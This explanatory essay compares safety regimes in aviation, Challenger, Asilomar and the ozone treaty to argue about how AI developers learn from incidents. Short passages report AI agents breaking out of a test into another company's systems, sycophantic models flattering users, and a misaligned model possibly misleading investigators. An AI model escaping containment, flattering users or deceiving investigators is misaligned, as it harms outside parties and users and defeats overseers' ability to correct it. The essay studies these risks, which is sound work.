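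Pilots file most of the reports, but anyone can file one, including controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff, who include experienced pilots and controllers, handle them. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clear up details. They remove anything that could identify the people involved, return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as a dated receipt, and then destroy the original. However, NASA refers reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

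Reporters also get limited immunity. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still find that a pilot broke a regulation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
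- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The FAA can still act on other evidence, such as a controller's complaint, and the pilot can then produce the receipt. The agency promises not to ask NASA for the reports and says that NASA has never breached their confidentiality. The arrangement is clever because the person who admits a mistake benefits personally and the people who read the admission cannot punish it.

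When analysts find a hazard, they send an alert to an organisation that could correct it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might misread in bad weather. Another alert led an FAA office to have charts corrected because they disagreed about which way aircraft should circle while waiting near a beacon. These are small faults, but so was the missing altitude on the side view of the Dulles chart. NASA also puts selected reports in a public database and publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter, so pilots can learn from mistakes at other airlines.

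### What 12,000 reports a month can show

In June 2026, the system received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts (NASA, *General Aviation in Complex Airspace*, 2026). Since 1976, it has received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

Alerts used to be much more common relative to reports. According to a 1976 NASA technical memorandum, the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts in its first quarter, or one alert for about every 11 reports. In June 2026 it issued one for about every 340. Staff may have dealt with many of the obvious hazards early on, but the offer of immunity probably also attracts reports with little safety value. One pilot in the newsletter described straying half a mile into restricted airspace near Monterey, California, for about a minute. Immunity gives a pilot in that position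 a good reason to file even if nobody learns anything from the report.

The number of reports is a bad measure of danger. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic kept most aircraft on the ground. NASA warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample. They are better for explaining why a known type of mistake happens than for estimating how often.

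NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The agency claims a part in several reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. But TWA 514 led to changes besides the reporting system. It prompted calls for equipment that warns pilots of approaching terrain and for changes in how controllers communicate (Werfelman, 2024). A simple comparison of accident rates before and after 1976 therefore could not separate the effect of reporting from that of these other changes.

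NASA cannot order anyone to correct a hazard. In the August 2026 newsletter, a controller describes two aircraft on a collision course near Teterboro airport in New Jersey, begs somebody to change the airspace, and writes that controllers "have been screaming about this for years". NASA does not verify the reports it prints, so the controller may be exaggerating. But if the account is accurate, the people responsible for the airspace have received the same kind of warning, with the same result so far, as the one TWA gave the FAA in 1970.

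### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty sensor data, and the pilots could not override it in time. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use the crashes as one of three historical warnings for AI companies. (The phrase in their title means the gradual acceptance of a known departure from design because nothing bad has followed yet, and the next section returns to it.)

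Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and modified the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The modified aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upwards. During development Boeing made changes, each assessed as acceptable, that gave MCAS more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, so one broken part could activate it.

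A system like ASRS is poorly suited to catching this kind of fault because it relies on reports from people who were present about what happened and why. A crew could report that the nose had dropped for no clear reason, but they could not see from the cockpit that the software relied on one sensor. Certification, in which a regulator checks a design before passengers fly on it, should have caught that. But Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the safety analysis. Barkett and colleagues also cite a congressional investigation which found that FAA managers had overruled concerns raised by their own engineers.

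The Lion Air crash was a more obvious warning than a small anomaly, and the FAA's own risk calculation projected further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying, and told crews how to respond to the fault while Boeing worked on new software.

A hypothetical fleet shows how a regulator could accept both the projection and the decision to keep flying. Suppose that the fleet makes 5 million flights a year, that a sensor fault triggers the software on 4 flights in every million, and that crews fail to recover 1 time in 100. The expected number of crashes is

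5,000,000 × 0.000004 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year.

Over 40 years, that comes to eight crashes, which nobody would accept. But if the manufacturer can replace the software in six months, the expected number of crashes before the fix is only 0.1. A regulator might require the fix without grounding the fleet, particularly if it thinks instructions to pilots will lower the risk in the meantime.

This reasoning has two problems. A 1 in 10 chance of losing another airliner within six months is still very high for commercial flying. The result also depends on how often crews fail to recover, which is probably the hardest number to estimate. If they fail 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the expected number of crashes before the fix rises from 0.1 to 1. After one crew has failed to recover, a regulator should be reluctant to assume a low failure rate.

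Barkett and colleagues see the same self-certification in AI, where developers define the safety tests, run them, and enforce the policies meant to restrict their own releases. They add that the knowledge needed to check an advanced model builds up mainly in the companies that make such models. The similarity is real, but Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases cannot show how often self-certification ends badly. The three disasters were chosen because investigators had documented them so well.

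They recommend that AI should have its own versions of both the NTSB and ASRS. The second would be harder to copy than it looks. The FAA can reward pilots for reporting because it could otherwise fine them or suspend their certificates. AI engineers do not need a licence, so a regulator has much less to offer them in return for an honest report. (Laws that require AI companies to report incidents, covered later, rely on compulsion instead.)

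### Whether AI can improve as aviation did

People who are optimistic about learning from AI accidents often point to aviation. They argue that researchers can foresee only some faults, while real accidents show in detail how a system fails, so engineers can reproduce the failure and work out how to prevent it. Aviation did this crash by crash, without waiting for proof that flying was safe. On this view, a small AI accident is useful mainly for what it teaches engineers, whether or not it alarms politicians. Pausing development until AI is safe would then be self-defeating, because it would cut off the experience that safety work needs.

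This argument assumes that the accidents are small enough to recover from. The collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977 killed 583 people (Ortega, 2025, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*), but the airlines and regulators were still there to learn from it. A later section covers whether people could also recover and learn from a serious AI accident.

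The argument also assumes that investigators can find out what went wrong, and *Will there be warning shots?* disputes this. It is part of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting development of the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares credit detailed crash investigations with keeping fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. They also cite the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe, and to the pure oxygen atmosphere that made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

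By contrast, they say, an AI company whose model misbehaves retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the equivalent of the wire. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases in which users had suffered psychosis or killed themselves. They think nobody can do a detailed failure analysis of AI systems, because the systems are "grown and not crafted". They compare AI developers to alchemists who saw colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was the poison. They allow that a much more careful international effort might learn from a narrow escape.

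This reply overstates how far aviation depends on knowing the inner workings of whatever failed. The TWA aircraft had no mechanical fault. The failure was in the captain's judgement, whose inner workings nobody could inspect. The NTSB used the cockpit recording, the chart and the FAA's handbook to work out what had misled him, and it proposed clearer rules and better-defined terms. ASRS concentrates on human performance, so most of its work is of this kind. AI developers can investigate in a similar way. They can read the record of what an agent did, change its instructions or permissions, and run the same task again. They can also train versions of a model with and without the part of the training they suspect, to see whether the behaviour changes. These tests may identify a cause that developers can remove, even if they cannot explain how it worked inside the model.

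The reply is much stronger for misalignment. Investigators could assume that the TWA crew wanted to land safely, and NASA's analysts can learn a lot by phoning a pilot and asking why. A model's account of its behaviour, however, may not describe what produced it, and a misaligned model might have a reason to mislead investigators. Examining the model's internals is not yet a reliable check either. Ortega wants a government agency to have the power to investigate AI incidents and would give investigators some access to a model's internals, but mainly to speed up tests of its outward behaviour.

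Repairs are also harder to confirm in an AI model than in an aircraft. Once engineers knew that MCAS relied on one sensor, they could change the design, check the change and install it on every aircraft. A developer that has retrained a model without finding the cause of an unwanted behaviour can show only that the behaviour has become rarer in the situations it tested.

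## The Space Shuttle Challenger: damage that was noted and accepted

By January 1986, NASA had been collecting pilots' near-miss reports for almost ten years. On 28 January, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Seals in the same kind of joint had come back damaged from earlier flights, and NASA engineers had been measuring the problem since 1981, but NASA had kept launching shuttles.

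### Four years of damaged seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster had a steel case made of several sections, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The second ring backed up the first, and a layer of putty protected both from the burning fuel. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

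The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 pressure test, when the metal parts of the joint bent apart under load instead of pressing together and squeezing the rings as they should have. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". A few months later he drafted a memo in which he warned of gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", but the Commission found no reply to it.

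The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on a first ring in a field joint, the kind between sections of the case. Managers did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had bent, so a leak past the first ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

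Damage became common in 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held. NASA used these two numbers to approve flights on which it expected damage, although they differed by only about 5 per cent. A later test raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, compared this with the 0.053 inches eroded in 1981 and told the Commission that the safety margin was a factor of two and a half.

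NASA and Thiokol also knew that one of their safety checks was adding to the damage. To test the seals before launch, technicians pumped air into the joints, which could blow holes in the putty that later let jets of hot gas through. For the nozzle joints, where the case meets the rocket's nozzle, NASA raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch and then to 200. According to the Commission, the share of flights with damage in those joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. NASA kept the higher pressure because the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing if the pressure was lower.

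In April 1985, the first of the two rings in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, far more than the calculated maximum. The second ring also eroded, but it held. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until the problem was resolved or explained, and then waived it for six flights in a row. He blamed the failure on the low pressure used in that joint's leak test. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, argued to him that if the erosion calculation was wrong for nozzle joints, it might also be wrong for field joints.

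Some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. Roger Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that the same failure in a field joint could cost lives, and in October a colleague began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!". Yet in December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the erosion problem closed in its tracking system. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it". Marshall staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

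The reviews before each flight focused on damage outside the range of earlier experience. When a shuttle came back with worse damage than before, the range widened, and similar damage to a later O-ring counted as normal. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. Each safe return lowered people's estimate of the risk without changing the joint.

### Vaughan's explanation

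The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called this gradual acceptance of damage the normalisation of deviance. In her account, as Barkett and colleagues summarise it, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. They were wrong, but their belief fitted the information and ways of reasoning their organisation had given them. Vaughan was arguing against the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers weigh the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a safety rule and knowingly take the risk.

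The Commission was harder on the managers than Vaughan was. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, it concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and that they neither told senior officials nor acted promptly. The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. NASA could replace reckless managers, but if Vaughan is right, their successors would probably make the same decisions.

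The documents mostly support Vaughan. Thiokol and Marshall measured the erosion, ran tests and, from 1984, presented the results at reviews. People who knew they were risking lives would have had a reason to keep the erosion out of the records. The engineer who asked NASA to close the problem was on the team trying to fix the seals.

Vaughan's account is less convincing about what senior officials were told. After the January 1985 flight, the coldest until then, Mulloy gave an 18-page briefing that listed low temperature as a concern. The version that reached NASA headquarters was one page long and didn't mention temperature. The chief of the astronaut office later called the joint "the secret seal". Barkett and colleagues use Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" for information that gets lost through the division of labour and reporting up a hierarchy, without anyone deciding to hide it.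 That may be what happened here, but we can't tell from the shortened briefing alone whether its author wanted to save time or avoid a question.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Suppose that each launch had the same independent probability p of disaster. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. To find the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

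(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.117.

The flights had therefore ruled out only failure rates above about 12 per cent, or roughly one launch in eight or nine. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence, after n trials without a failure. NASA would have needed about 3,000 safe flights to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000.

The 12 per cent figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk. The safe flights were also some evidence of safety. A run of 24 would happen only about 8 per cent of the time with a failure rate of 1 in 10, but 38 per cent of the time at 1 in 25 and 79 per cent at 1 in 100. The record was therefore barely enough to distinguish a fairly dangerous vehicle from a much more dangerous one.

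The damaged rings provided more information than the number of safe returns. In that number, the April 1985 flight, on which one ring had failed and another was eroding, counts the same as a flight with perfect seals. The calculation also assumes that all launches are alike, but no shuttle had ever launched in weather like that of 28 January 1986.

### The flights that managers left out

In the spring of 1985, Thiokol engineers tested how cold affects the O-ring rubber. They squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint's movement at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. In a real booster, the second ring was unlikely to seal if it had not done so within a third of a second after ignition.

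On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol engineers argued for a delay in a conference call with NASA. Marshall's managers and Thiokol's executives rejected the delay. They had considered whether earlier damage was related to temperature, but they compared only the flights on which damage had occurred. The temperatures for those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern in the damage. This comparison could not show whether cold made damage more likely, because it left out the temperatures of the flights without damage. Teaching notes from the University of Waterloo use the call to illustrate the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

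With the undamaged flights included, the Rogers Commission found a clear pattern. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. This count covers only field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger, since several warm flights had nozzle damage as well. One of the 20 should also come out, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. That leaves seven damaged flights out of 23. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest would all be among the seven is

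7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004, or about 1 in 250.

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights comes from the same data. The leak test could also explain the damage, since all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure in the field joints. But only two of the 11 warm flights with the same high-pressure test had field-joint damage, so cold seems to have mattered apart from the leak test.

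Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the same 23 flights to estimate the danger at Challenger's launch temperature of 31°F. They used logistic regression, which in its simplest form fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT,

where p is the probability of damage, T is the temperature, and a and b are numbers chosen to match the data. They then estimated how likely damage was to become a catastrophic leak. The result was a probability of at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and at least 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F. (The resemblance to the 12 per cent above is a coincidence, since that figure is an upper limit that ignores temperature.) The estimate is uncertain because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. The managers could still have seen the direction of the trend from data they already had.

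If the true probability of failure was near 13 per cent, Challenger was likely to return safely. If it had, NASA could have cited a successful launch at 31°F at its next review.

### How people judge a lucky escape

Experiments suggest that people commonly treat a lucky escape as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who escaped failure by luck about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. An organisation that judges people this way has little reason to examine decisions that nearly ended in disaster.

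In a second set of studies, participants chose between safer and riskier options. One study was a computer exercise in which they set a vehicle's daily operations and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. Everyone saw data on failures, but those who also read about earlier near misses made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made the danger feel smaller to people who had not necessarily lowered their estimate of its probability. The riskier choices therefore may not be justified by the fact that a safe outcome is evidence of lower risk, as it was in the calculation for the 24 flights.

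A computer exercise leaves out the engineering arguments and pressure of a real launch, so it cannot show how much this effect contributed to Challenger. Near misses do not always make people complacent, and some can prompt them to act. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate a danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Leaders may influence how people interpret near misses. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a study of uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 found that people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency.

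NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003. A piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return, killing everyone on board. Foam had come off on earlier flights that landed safely. Engineers Ireland uses the accident to illustrate both the normalisation of deviance and outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Because a similar failure happened 17 years after Challenger and involved a different part, it is harder to blame Challenger on a few managers at Marshall.

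### The same argument about AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are drifting in a similar way. Besides structural secrecy and the self-certification they see in the 737 MAX case, they cite production pressure from competition between companies and between the United States and China. They also cite false assurance from prior success, in which people treat each release without a catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe.

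The statistical part of this argument is sound. If a developer had released ten models without a catastrophe, that record alone would rule out only a risk above 26 per cent per release. Even this assumes that the models are equally dangerous, but each new one is usually more capable than the last.

The evidence that AI companies reason this way is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues claim that, as at NASA, the burden of proof has moved to the people arguing for caution. The works they cite for this include a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race and a 2014 book, which can explain why such a shift might happen but cannot document one. More direct evidence comes from safety researchers who left AI companies and publicly complained that products came first, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees. Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 incident in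 which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. This shows a failure of containment, but showing normalisation would require evidence that staff had seen smaller escapes before and had come to accept them.

They acknowledge much of this, writing that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts could describe companies learning under difficult conditions. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. The review makes it more plausible that AI companies are prone to the same problem, but it cannot show that any particular company has it.

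Kroll and colleagues, who also draw on Vaughan's work, describe a better-documented AI failure. Developers of a healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had spent less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not notice this source of it, so the failure differs from normalisation of deviance, in which people notice a problem and get used to it.

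To tell normalisation from learning, Barkett and colleagues propose studying how companies revise their safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is normalising deviance. This test is worth trying, but NASA might have passed it. NASA raised the tolerable erosion from 0.095 to 0.125 inches because of new experimental data, then used the higher figure to argue that the joint had a wide margin. Researchers would also have to check whether the new information addressed the original problem, which in NASA's case was that gas was reaching the rings at all.

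AI developers would also need a standard to measure against. NASA and Thiokol had designed the joint on the assumption that gas would not reach the O-rings, so any erosion was a departure from the design that engineers could measure. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that with AI it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is an anomaly. Developers can partly solve this by writing down, before a test, which results would stop a release.

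Written limits are not enough if the people under pressure to release can set them aside. Barkett and colleagues therefore want the authority to halt a release to be independent of the managers who ship it. At Marshall, Mulloy was responsible both for getting the boosters ready to fly and for deciding whether the launch constraint on them still applied.

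## Gene splicing and the ozone layer: action on a scientific prediction

NASA launched Challenger despite having seen damaged O-rings for years. In two other cases, people restricted a technology before anyone had shown that it did harm. Molecular biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 because they feared creating new diseases, which never appeared. In 1987 governments agreed to limit chemicals that scientists expected to damage the ozone layer, and the damage was worse than predicted.

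### The gene-splicing pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. To copy the new molecule, they put it into a bacterium that multiplies quickly, usually *E. coli*. But strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, so a harmful gene might spread from a laboratory worker to the public.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an early experiment of this kind with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted colleagues and that autumn postponed putting the virus's DNA into *E. coli*. The next year, researchers found an enzyme that cut DNA and left the ends sticky, which made splicing much easier. Biologists who heard about the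 new method at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. By the time it met in April 1974, other scientists were requesting materials for the same type of experiment that he had given up, according to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*. That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment:

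- giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria.

They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two of the signers, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed the new method. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

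The scientists had a real case to draw on as well as theory. In the early 1960s, researchers had discovered the monkey virus SV40 in some batches of polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells. Several million people had received contaminated vaccine. Experts who reviewed the evidence in January 1973 found no sign of a change in cancer rates. The contamination was arguably a near miss, although the virus was natural, and it made it easier to imagine an organism spreading widely before anyone noticed.

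### The Asilomar conference

In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They faced an awkward problem, which *Trust in Science* describes: to find out how dangerous the new organisms were, somebody had to make them. The solution was to do the research behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

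| Level | Possible harm | Examples of precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and expected to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism, but no sign that they are much more harmful | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| Moderate | Significant disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
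| High | Severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, thoroughly tested bacteria that can grow only in the laboratory |

The organisers also listed experiments that nobody should yet do at any level, such as splicing genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

To make gene splicing safe, scientists put most faith in using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Suppose a bacterium has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 1 in 1 million chance of surviving. The chance of both is 1 in a billion, far lower than better gloves and air locks could plausibly achieve. But this depends on the survival estimate being right, and the weakened bacteria that scientists later developed proved hardier than expected.

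On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume most experiments under these safeguards. Four or five people opposed the statement, including James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. The NIH issued its own guidelines in 1976. They were compulsory only for researchers funded by the NIH or some other bodies, but companies followed them too.

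### A danger that did not appear

Grace (2015) studied the case in *The Asilomar Conference* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. She concluded that the dangers were "close to non-existent". By 1977, experts had decided that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut infection, and the NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. Biologists have also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature.

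Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will accept a voluntary pause before any accident has happened, but not that the pause prevented one. The scientists may still have been right to be cautious, since a small chance of an epidemic can justify a short delay. Grace says scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better, and she finds no strong evidence either way.

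She also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures halve the illness. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they gain the world only about a month. With escapes occurring at random at a rate of r per month, the probability of getting through t months without one is

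e^(−rt).

The chance of going a year without an escape is about 0.000006 if escapes average one a month, and 0.0025 if they average one every two months. The second figure is 400 times higher, but the chance of disaster is still more than 99 per cent. Precautions that make failures rarer are much less useful when people cannot recover from each failure than when they can.

Other writers are more critical of how the scientists made their decisions. Grace cites Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy and complained that the conference focused on experiments its participants wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and misuse. The organisers had deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Krimsky also suggests that they refused to publish one group's dissent at length because visible disagreement might have led outsiders to take control.

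Henry Bourne, another writer Grace cites, claims that participants were too intimidated to speak or vote honestly. If so, the lopsided vote is weak evidence of what they believed. But Bourne relies on the recollections of Cohen and Boyer, who were critics of the process, and Cohen was confident enough to vote against the statement. There is stronger evidence of self-interest. Berg, Watson and another organiser, Maxine Singer, all noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe while worrying about other people's. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work.

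The public had little say. The activist group Science for the People sent the conference an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the technology wisely alone, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry disputes afterwards, including court cases and bills in Congress. The scientists largely avoided the federal regulation they feared, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban.

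According to Grace, Asilomar dealt with much more immediate dangers than many of the efforts to reduce AI risk that people often compare it with. Those efforts concern dangers that may be 15 or more years away, whereas the biologists were worried about experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers more than five years ahead. The ozone case is closer to AI risk in this respect.

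### The prediction about the ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere, a high layer of the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause cancer. Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and thousands of other products. CFCs were cheap, nontoxic and nonflammable, and nobody had considered what they might do in the stratosphere.

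In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, outlines their reasoning. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

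In the first reaction, a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule (O₃). In the second, the chlorine comes free again, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

Waiting for proof was risky because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for more than a century. If a gas has an average lifetime of 100 years, the share left t years after emissions stop is e^(−t/100), so 61 per cent would remain after 50 years.

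Governments acted in stages:

- In 1977, the US Congress allowed regulation of any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so regulators did not have to prove harm. The United States and several other countries banned CFCs from most spray cans.
- In 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research, monitoring and cooperation but did not limit CFCs.
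- Later in 1985, British scientists published evidence of what became known as the ozone hole. In early spring, ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s.
- On 16 September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals.
- In March 1988, an international scientific panel reported conclusive evidence that these chemicals had caused the hole.

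### What the ozone hole changed

AI Impacts' catalogue of warning signs lists both treaties as results of the hole's discovery. This is wrong about the Vienna Convention, because governments adopted it before the British scientists published. Rumours of the discovery probably did not have much influence either. The scientists had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic, and American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the hole because their computers automatically rejected such low readings as errors. The convention also set no limits on CFCs, so it does not look like a response to a sudden emergency.

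The hole's part in the Montreal Protocol is harder to judge. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the discovery with spurring governments to act, and ADST, an organisation that records the history of American diplomacy, gives a similar account. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagrees. He told the Senate in 2005 that during the negotiations most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly, since their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years at existing emission levels. In his view, governments were preventing a future danger rather than reacting to harm.

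Benedick had first-hand knowledge of the treaty because he helped to negotiate it, but he may also have wanted to emphasise its foresight. His evidence mainly shows that the ozone hole was not scientific proof. Even unexplained, the hole could have frightened voters and ministers, and Benedick himself calls it alarming. The formal negotiations began in late 1986, after the hole was discovered, but also after a major assessment by about 150 scientists that had started in 1984. The hole probably made the agreement easier to reach, but we cannot tell from the dates alone by how much.

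Its later effect is much clearer. According to Benedick, governments moved quickly to strengthen the treaty after the 1988 findings, which also showed that ozone had declined over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight to more than 90, and industrialised countries phased out the original CFCs faster than the negotiators had imagined. So governments accepted the first limits based on an unproven theory, but went much further once they had evidence of damage.

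### Substitutes for CFCs

Another explanation for the Montreal Protocol is that the chemical industry stood to gain from it. DuPont, a large American producer, was developing substitutes that it could sell at a higher profit. In September 1986, three months before the formal negotiations began, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs announced that it would accept international controls. This removed a powerful source of opposition in the United States.

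But substitutes were not ready for every use. European companies were still resisting controls, and their governments insisted that alternatives did not exist or were too expensive. Benedick says that the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best available technology, and that the prospect of a shrinking CFC market made companies invest. Within four months of the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. The telephone company AT&T found that a chemical from citrus fruit could replace one CFC.

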